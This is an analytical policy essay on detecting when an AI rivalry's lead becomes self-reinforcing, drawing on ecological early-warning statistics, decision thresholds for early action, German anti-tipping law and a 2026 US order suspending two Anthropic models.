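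Recessions recur, so economists have data on both recessions and expansions. A rivalry in AI might shift from convergence to divergence only once, so an analyst would have to assume beforehand how fast a diverging lead grows, and the model's warnings would depend on that assumption.

Finding a break also does not show what caused it. *Regime-Switching Models*, an overview of these methods, associates such breaks with financial crises and abrupt changes in government policy. New export controls could widen a gap suddenly without making it self-reinforcing.

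### Measuring the feedback itself

Direct measurement could find a shift before the gap shows one. In Burtsev's model of AI research, small improvements grow from one generation of systems to the next when the number R is above 1. Little changes visibly at the moment R crosses that line. Near the threshold, the effect of a small improvement grows each year at a rate of about

d × (R − 1) ÷ (1 + d × R × τ)

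where d is how fast the effect would fade without feedback, and τ is the time a developer needs to turn a better model into better research. Suppose that the effect would lose nearly two-thirds of its size in a year without feedback (d = 1) and that τ is half a year. If R rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the effect goes from shrinking by about 7 percent a year to growing by about 6 percent. On a chart of test scores, this would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. Scores can also rise quickly while R is below 1, because the developer has bought more computing power.

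Burtsev lists what researchers would need to measure instead:

- how much a better model raises the productivity of later research
- how much of that gain survives testing and gets into the next model
- how long a development cycle takes
- how quickly further progress gets harder
- how much each developer gains from the others' improvements

MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench already test how well AI agents do parts of AI research, such as machine-learning engineering, running experiments and reproducing published papers. But an agent that does well on these tests may not speed up a real laboratory, where people still have to check its work and experiments have to wait for chips. Burtsev also mentions proposals to track how widely developers use AI in research, how researchers spend their time, and how AI assistance affects later progress.

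A developer could measure the first item on the list by randomly assigning research projects to its newest model or an older one, giving both groups the same staff and computing power, and comparing their progress. Repeating this with each generation of models would let it see whether the gain was growing.

A lead compounds only if the leader's feedback is also strong relative to what leaks to the follower. In the earlier example of two similar laboratories, each got back 1.2 of its own improvements and 0.1 of the other's, so a lead of 1 became 1.1. Suppose researchers estimated the 1.2 with a standard error of 0.2 and the 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1. There would be roughly a one-in-three chance that the true figure for the lead was below 1, in which case the lead would shrink. Direct measurement could therefore give an earlier answer than scores, but that answer might still be unclear.

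It might also identify the kind of feedback, which strongly affects whether denial works. In Sytsma's equations, only an explosion makes the leader's technology pull further ahead when both sides use AI equally widely. Checking for this is a better test than speed, which Sytsma suggests as a clue, because a flywheel can widen a gap about as fast as an explosion.

### What could five years of data show?

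An illustrative calculation shows how little a short record of the gap can reveal. Suppose that one log gap halves every five years and another grows by 10 percent a year. From one quarter to the next, the first keeps about 0.966 of its size and the second is multiplied by about 1.025. These numbers are the persistence a from the earlier equation. With n observations, the standard error of an estimate of a is roughly

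√((1 − a²) ÷ n)

For a = 0.966 and 20 quarters, the standard error is 0.058. The cases of a shrinking lead and a growing lead differ by 0.059, which is about one standard error with five years of data.

A government that accepts false alarms in 5 percent of shrinking leads would detect only about 27 percent of growing ones. To detect 90 percent, it would have to accept false alarms in about 60 percent of shrinking leads. If it considered only these two possibilities, initially put the chance of a growing lead at 20 percent, and then obtained an estimate of exactly 1.025, it should raise that chance only to about 30 percent.

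Measuring more often does not help. Monthly data provide three times as many observations, but the gap changes less between them, so the two cases are still about one standard error apart. The government would need about 20 years of data to separate them by two standard errors.

The formula is rough when a is close to 1 and does not work for a gap that grows. In short records, estimates of a tend to be too low and their errors are lopsided. The formula also assumes the gap has been fluctuating around a normal level, which is zero in this example. A large, steady lead would be easier to classify.

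Suppose that random events change the log gap by about 0.05 each quarter, which typically produces a net change of roughly 0.2 over five years. If the leader starts with five times the follower's income, after five years it will have about 2.2 times as much if the gap is shrinking and about 14 times as much if it is growing. The difference between these two outcomes, measured in the log gap, is about eight times the random change. If the leader starts only 10 percent ahead, it will end up about 5 or 17 percent ahead, and the difference is only half the random change. A shift is therefore hardest to detect when the lead is small, which is also when a follower's policies usually have the most leverage.

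### How often do the alarms fail?

Ecologists have measured the error rates of some of these methods. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) used data from a simulated population heading for collapse, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and an Antarctic ice record of an ancient glaciation. For each dataset, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, then generated 500 artificial series from each model. They tested how well rising variance distinguished the two kinds of series, compared with a more demanding method that calculates which model fits the data better.

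| Data | Observations | Shifts detected with 5% false alarms: variance | Shifts detected with 5% false alarms: model comparison | False alarms when detecting 90% of shifts: variance | False alarms when detecting 90% of shifts: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

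The water flea data are the closest in number of observations to five years of quarterly AI data. With so few observations, rising variance detected 5 percent of the shifts and raised false alarms in 5 percent of the stable series, which is no better than chance. The model comparison did better but missed two-thirds of the shifts. With 121 observations, the model comparison made no errors, but variance was still almost useless.

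These conditions favour the methods, because the artificial series came from the same models the methods assume. Boettiger and Hastings point out that most earlier research had tested warning signals on systems already known to be approaching a shift. Such tests cannot show how often the signals appear in stable systems. In one of their simulations, a stable population showed a strong upward trend in autocorrelation by chance.

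O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested several families of indicators on long plankton records from nine real lakes. They classified 44 series as leading up to a tipping point and 242 as not. The best approach, which combined several series and added new data step by step, was right 59 percent of the time with monthly data and 71 percent with yearly data, but both margins of error included 50 percent. The classic method, which uses one series and a moving window, was right only 29 percent of the time with yearly data.

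One form of EWSNet, a machine-learning model, detected 92 percent of the approaching shifts in monthly data, but it also raised false alarms for 80 percent of the series that were not approaching one. A second form cut the false alarm rate to 23 percent but detected only 12 percent of the shifts. If 15 of every 100 series were approaching a shift, as in this collection, the first form would raise about 14 correct alarms and 68 false ones. An alarm would therefore raise the estimated chance of a shift only from 15 to 17 percent.

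O'Brien and colleagues also found that many abrupt changes in the lakes were not tipping points as the theory describes them. Plant and animal plankton in the same lake could change in different ways. This is a reason to track AI progress in programming, hacking and science separately, since an average could hide a lead that was compounding in only one of them.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* reports a more encouraging result from an experiment on an entire lake. Researchers gradually added predatory fish over three years to destabilise the food web, and monitored a similar neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. However, the researchers knew what was driving the change and had a second lake to compare against, whereas there is no second AI rivalry to use for comparison.

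### Would a warning come in time?

Even a correct alarm is useful only if a policy can still take effect. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) examined this with a simulated lake fishery. Large predatory fish dominate the lake at first, but if too few of their young survive, smaller fish that eat those young can take over. Fishing for the predators can push the lake toward that shift, and so can building along the shore, which removes the fallen trees where their young hide.

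People can stop fishing quickly, so cutting the catch could prevent a permanent change even ten years after the shift had begun, according to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009). But restoring the shoreline had to start at least 45 years before the shift, because new trees take decades to grow and fall into the water.

The warning signals became strong only once the shift was under way, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary, *Turning back from the brink* (2010). That was early enough for a fast policy but usually too late for a slow one. Biggs and colleagues recommend working out in advance which level of an indicator should trigger action, instead of waiting to confirm a rise.

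*Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems* (Contamin and Ellison, 2009) found a similar problem in a model of a lake polluted by phosphorus. Even if managers could respond quickly and forcefully, they needed at least 20 years' warning to bring the chance of a shift below 5 percent. The warning time needed rose exponentially as the response slowed. The best of the six indicators tested tracked rapid fluctuations, but all six lost much of their power when random variation increased.

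When the phosphorus came from a factory pipe, the lake became clear again fairly soon after the discharge stopped. Recovery took longer when the source was farmland, because the soil kept releasing phosphorus long after farmers had stopped adding it.

The time spans in years apply only to lakes, but the distinction between fast and slow policies is useful for AI. A government can stop renting out computing power within days, but it needs years to build chip factories. A ban on new chip sales does not remove the chips a rival already has. A country that depends on slow policies would need a much earlier signal than a country that could cut off something the leader uses every day.

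### Why AI is harder to monitor than a lake

The public record contains only a handful of important AI releases a year, so analysts have few observations, and the tests keep changing. A new scoring method can move every model's score, and analysts looking for breaks in the trend could easily mistake this for a shift unless they first ran the old models through the new tests.

Developers may also keep their most important models hidden, so public scores could converge even as the leader pulls away. More sensitive statistics cannot correct for this, because the hidden models are not in the data.

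Some shifts give no warning even in good data. Boettiger and Hastings describe three such cases: a large external shock, a chance fluctuation that carries the system across a boundary, and a change in conditions too fast to leave a trend. Plausible counterparts in AI are a sudden government embargo, a lucky discovery by a laboratory, and AI taking over most of a company's research within a few months. In Burtsev's model, a breakthrough that opens up new research opportunities raises R at once, so there is no gradual approach to the threshold to detect.

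The competition may also have been diverging from the start, as it was in about four-fifths of Sytsma's runs, in which case there is no shift to detect. Critical slowing down appears as a converging system approaches the threshold, a CUSUM needs a normal period to compare with, and a regime-switching model needs examples of both regimes. A government that watched only for a shift could therefore miss a lead that was already compounding. Direct measurement and a test for explosive growth would still apply.

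### Which signals could come first?

Changes in research feedback should appear first, followed by changes in test scores and then in national income. Suppose a leader's technology is 10 percent better than the follower's and the log gap starts to grow by 10 percent a year. After a year, the leader's technology will be only about 11 percent better. Experiments inside the laboratory might detect the stronger feedback within one or two development cycles, long before such a small change in the gap could be distinguished from noise.

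The table lists the most useful indicators in roughly the order in which they might change.

| Indicator | Possible sign of divergence | Who could see it first | What others would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research gained from a newer model | The gain grows with each generation, and grows more at the leader than at followers | The developer and evaluators working inside it | Results of the same controlled experiment at several developers |
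| Length of a development cycle | The leader's cycles get shorter and followers' do not | The developer | The dates when each model finished training and when researchers began to use it |
| Gap between internal models | The leader's best internal model moves further ahead of the follower's | Each developer, and any government or inspectors that test both | Confidential scores on the same unpublished tests |
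| Learning from use | Data from users improve the leader's models more than the follower's | The developer | Comparisons of models trained with and without those data |
| Reinvestment in hardware | A larger share of the leader's extra income goes into computing power | Developers, cloud companies and chip sellers | Revenue, spending and working computing capacity each quarter |
| Follower's recovery time | Each strong release by the leader takes longer to match | Anyone, for public models | Release dates, and old and new models scored on the same tests |
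| Income gap | The log gap grows faster as it widens | National statistical offices | Comparable national accounts |

Hardware figures are easier to interpret alongside data on how much of the hardware is in use. More hardware could restart self-reinforcing growth that a shortage had stopped if the leader's chips are fully used and customers are waiting, but it may add little if many chips are idle. Cloud companies could report how much capacity they have and how much of it is in use without naming their customers.

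Using several indicators would help most if their errors were independent, but often they will not be. A single strong model can raise test scores, attract users and bring in money for hardware within a few months, so all three indicators may rise because of one release. An increase in the research gain over several generations would be more convincing evidence of pulling away than three indicators that all moved after the same release.

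A leader's own government is best placed to get the early signals. It could require its largest developers to run the same experiments and report the results, along with the dates and scores of their internal models. It should ask for this before it suspects a shift, because the results will mean little without earlier ones for comparison. The reports can leave out how the models work, but they should still be confidential, because even the news that a method works can help competitors, as it did with OpenAI's o1.

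Two countries that had agreed to restrain AI development could each give inspectors the same information. The inspectors would need access to research records as well as chips, because counting chips would not show that a laboratory had found a way to get more research out of each one.

A follower with no such agreement would have to rely on public scores, company accounts, chip shipments and whatever its intelligence services could learn. It could measure its own research gains but not the leader's, so it could not tell from its own gains alone whether the leader's feedback was stronger than its own. Most of its evidence would come from the lower half of the table, where signs of divergence are likely to appear late.

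## When is it worth acting before the shift is proven?

Proof that a lead is compounding will probably come late, especially for a follower, whose policies may achieve little by then. But a government that acts without proof may spend money and lose goodwill trying to stop a lead that would have shrunk anyway.

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the general problem the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, a government could easily steer it, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how. By the time the harm is plain, the technology has become part of the economy, and control is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by then many people have a stake in the technology and will resist change. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem and advised governments to prefer decisions they could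 later reverse.

In 1987 the economic historian Paul David described a similar difficulty with technical standards, such as rival formats for video recorders. As users gather around one standard, a government has only a brief and uncertain period, which David called a narrow window, to change the outcome at moderate cost. He called governments blind giants because they have the most influence when they know least about which standard is better. If they back the wrong one, they create "angry orphans", users whose equipment nobody supports any more. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David later recommended keeping options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like.

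Deciding whether to act before the shift is proven is hardest for policies that become less effective as the lead widens, and much easier for a leading developer that wants to pause alone.

### Two ways to be wrong

An example with invented numbers shows how likely divergence must be before early action is worthwhile. Suppose a compounding lead would cause the follower a loss of 100, and a policy against it costs 10. The policy prevents the loss half the time if it begins now, but only a fifth of the time if the follower waits for proof. A follower that waits bears the policy's cost only if the lead turns out to be compounding. On these numbers, acting now has the lower expected loss if the probability of a compounding lead is above 25%.

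| | The lead would have faded | The lead is compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Wait for proof | 0 | 10 + 80 = 90 |

Acting needlessly wastes 10, and waiting wrongly costs an extra 30. Early action pays if the probability of divergence is above

cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of waiting wrongly) = 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25%

The follower should therefore act even if it thinks the lead will probably fade, as long as it puts the chance of divergence above one in four.

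The threshold for acting early depends on how much better early action works than late action. In Sytsma's simulations with an intelligence explosion, waiting for a fivefold lead cut strong denial's success rate from about 25 to 11.5 percent. With the other assumptions unchanged, waiting when the shift is real would lose only 13.5 percentage points, so acting early would be worthwhile if the shift were more than 43 percent likely. Without an explosion, the follower would lose little by waiting for proof.

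The example also assumes that the shift will eventually be proven. If the follower had to rely on five years of data, which would probably fail to show a growing lead, the threshold would fall from 25 to about 20 percent, because waiting would often mean never acting.

Cheaper measures lower the threshold much more. Suppose the follower can cancel its policy once the lead starts to fade, after spending 3 instead of 10. Early action is then worthwhile if the chance of divergence is above 3 ÷ 33, or 9 percent.

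Canceling a policy may not undo its effects. If a country stops exporting a metal for a year, its customers may open mines elsewhere and will keep them open when exports resume. If the AI lead it was responding to turns out not to have required action, the country will have used up its leverage unnecessarily.

### The case for waiting

Waiting can improve the choice of policy as well as the evidence for the shift. A follower that doesn't know whether the leader is short of chips may choose a measure that has no effect, as often happened with containment in the simulations. Another year of study would not reduce the overall chance of success if it raised that chance by as much as the delay lowered it.

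Amodei makes a similar argument about safety laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the main risks. Amodei says Anthropic had the same problem with its own safety policy. If it committed to a rigid list of requirements for future models, 95 percent of the effort would very likely go to items that hardly mattered. The company therefore supported transparency laws first and began asking for stricter rules in 2026, when it thought the risks were clear. It also had a commercial interest in avoiding strict rules until then.

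Early action can also damage useful competition. Companies invest partly to get ahead, and they have less reason to invest if the government treats every lead as a threat. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits on releasing and exporting advanced models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing ones.

A rival may also retaliate. In the example, if expected retaliation doubled the cost of the policy, whether the policy began early or late, the threshold would rise from 25 to 40 percent. Retaliation could also produce the divergence the follower feared. If the leader responded to an embargo by cutting off access to its models, it would reduce the copying that had been closing the gap.

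Early rules may also entrench the companies already in front. The same test costs a small company a larger share of its income than it costs a large one, and regulators who write rules early tend to learn what is practical from the companies they are regulating. Exempting companies below a certain size protects start-ups, but not a challenger that has just outgrown the exemption.

### Preparing without acting

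A government can answer many of these objections by preparing a policy without putting it into effect. It can draft the regulations, train inspectors and agree with allies on how to share the losses from an embargo. Suppose this preparation costs 1 unit and raises the chance that late action succeeds from 20 to 35 percent.

| | The lead would have faded | The lead is compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Wait without preparing | 0 | 90 |
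| Prepare, then wait for proof | 1 | 76 |
| Act now | 10 | 60 |

Preparing is better than doing nothing if the chance of divergence is above 7 percent, and acting now is better than preparing only if the chance is above 36 percent. Without the option to prepare, acting now would be better than doing nothing if the chance were above 25 percent.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a similar approach for the United States. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient, develop defences against rivals' military AI, and keep as many options open as possible whatever course the technology takes. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

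Preparation has its own problems. A leader that sees a rival organising an embargo can start stockpiling, which makes the embargo less likely to work. A law that gives ministers emergency powers over AI companies may tempt them to use those powers for other purposes.

### Germany's rule against tipping

German competition law already allows courts to act before they have proof of lasting harm. Online marketplaces are prone to tipping, a form of lock-in where buyers and sellers attract each other until one platform has nearly all of them. *Modernizing the Law on Abuse of Market Power in the Digital Age* (Haucap, Kerber and colleagues, 2019) summarises their study for the German economics ministry. They argue that it is better to intervene too often than too rarely in such markets, because competition is so hard to restore after a market tips. But they oppose making intervention easier in general,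 partly because companies would no longer know what was legal. They propose a narrow ban on strategies that stop customers from using several platforms or switching between them, with an exception for companies that can justify the practice.

Section 20(3a) of the competition act, which took effect in January 2021, is broader. It applies to platforms with "superior market power", which can fall well short of dominance. Such a platform may not hinder competitors from building their own user networks if doing so creates a serious risk to competition. Nobody has to show that the market has begun to tip. According to Hausfeld's *First practical experiences with the private enforcement of the German ‘tipping paragraph’*, lawmakers acted this early because tipping is hard to predict, can happen quickly and is often irreversible.

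A Berlin court first used the rule less than three months later. ImmoScout24, the leading German property site, gave estate agents a 10 percent discount if they listed 95 percent of their properties only on its site for the first seven days. A smaller competitor, Immowelt, sued. The first week matters because it brings 56 percent of all contacts, as Taylor Wessing's *Legal protection against tipping* (2021) reports. Immowelt also showed that its bookings had fallen as agents took up the discount, according to Clifford Chance's *First application of new German prohibition on platform market tipping* (2021). The court banned the discount in April 2021.

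ImmoScout24 tried again with 75 percent of listings for 14 days, and then with an option for agents to switch the obligation off. The court banned both versions. In 2022, ImmoScout24 withdrew its appeal against the first ban after a higher court indicated that it would reject it. That court also said that a merely hypothetical risk is not enough for the rule to apply, and that a platform may still take customers from its rivals by offering a better service.

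The two sides' advisers disagree about how much evidence such cases need. The Hausfeld lawyers, who represented Immowelt, think the rule is well suited to quick injunctions. Frontier Economics advised ImmoScout24, and its *First final judgement based on new tipping paragraph in German competition law* stresses that acting too soon could stop innovation and calls for detailed economic analysis.

All four decisions in the rule's first year or so concerned this one discount, and nobody can know whether the market would have tipped without them. The rule could work quickly because it targets conduct that a court can easily observe and forbid. If the judges were wrong, ImmoScout24 lost a discount scheme but kept its customers and its technology.

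A government could apply the same idea to AI by banning a leading company from rewarding customers for using only its models. Trailing companies would then keep more of their users and continue to learn from them. Such a rule would do little about a lead based on computing power or on AI that speeds up research, and no court could enforce it between the United States and China.

### Deciding in advance

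A government or company can also decide now what it will do when a measurement crosses a certain level. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, requires stronger safeguards for models with certain dangerous abilities. In May 2025 the company applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model had such abilities, because it could not rule them out.

Amodei proposes a legal version with two stages. Developers would have to submit any model that used more than a set amount of computing power to independent tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks grow faster. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less of it. But a false alarm at the first stage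 leads only to a test, so the threshold can be low.

The US government has built part of such a system. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that told national security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a compulsory system would need the same kind of test. The administration reportedly completed the details in August and declined to publish them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Keeping the details secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass, but it also makes releases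 harder to plan.

These thresholds all depend on a single model. A threshold based on the gap between two developers is harder to design because both can influence the gap. If the leading developer knew that a 12-month lead would bring an embargo, it could delay its releases to keep its public lead at 10 months.

### Nineteen days in June

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act against a leading domestic company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that an order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not separate them from other users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

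Officials feared that attackers could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details, that the flaws found in the demonstration it had seen were minor, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

The order was fast because it used an existing power. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and has often done so for sales of chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

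However, the order's legal basis was uncertain. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

After two weeks, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both returned to their usual users on 1 July. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic had promised to give the government early access to new models and to work on a common scale for the severity of attacks on safeguards. However, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials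 to lift the order.

The government had the authority, or at least acted as if it did, and had an action ready. But it didn't publish a standard that the models had failed or say when it would reconsider, so other developers could not tell what would lead to a similar order. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish the technical thresholds that concern it.

The episode is good evidence that a government can still stop a leading company from offering a model, even when the company is worth about a trillion dollars. It is much weaker evidence that a government can slow the growth of a company's lead, because the order restricted the use of two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic from training another. The government of a country that is behind has no such power over a foreign company.

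### How much time do officials think they have?

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants had to advise the president on how to respond.

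Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously some options that could have made a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

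The exercise cannot show how often real officials would choose each course, and its 12-month deadline encouraged haste. But the same disagreement also arises in the two-error example. An official who thinks late action would be useless should act now if the chance of divergence is above 20 percent. One who thinks late action would work 45 percent of the time, almost as often as early action, should wait unless the chance is above 67 percent. If the chance is between those thresholds, the two would give opposite advice even if they agreed about everything else.

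Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. Officials could also agree in advance on what they mean by AGI, which is harder to do calmly once a company has announced it.

### What a usable trigger needs

A trigger for early action needs a measure the decision-maker can observe, a body with clear legal authority, an action ready to use, and a date for review. The table gives an illustrative trigger for each kind of policy.

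| Who acts | Measure | Authority | Prepared action | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's own government | Research gains from new models grow for two generations, and faster at the leader than at its followers | A safety agency with a legal right to the results | Independent tests before the company uses its next model in research | After 90 days |
| A follower | Several strong releases by the leader in a row, each taking longer to match than the last | The trade ministry, with cabinet approval | Export limits that allies have agreed to join | After six months |
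| Two countries with an agreement | Inspectors find an unreported data centre above an agreed size | A joint commission | Immediate inspection, and a right to resume work if the other side refuses | Within 30 days |

The review matters most for a policy that began on weak evidence. In another German competition case, the Federal Cartel Office re-examined a joint venture that builds fibre-optic networks in March 2026, because the partners had missed some targets and an earlier order was about to expire. Most of the original concerns had faded, according to SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The office closed the case in return for new commitments lasting until the end of 2030. Without a fixed date, officials can easily leave an unnecessary policy in place, since they would take the blame if they ended it and the danger returned.

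The measure a government uses to detect a shift determines how often it acts needlessly. If the time a follower takes to match each release varies at random, three releases in a row will show rising times by chance one time in six. Four in a row will do so one time in 24, but the government may have to wait several more months for the fourth. It could therefore start talks with its allies after the third release and impose export limits only after the fourth.
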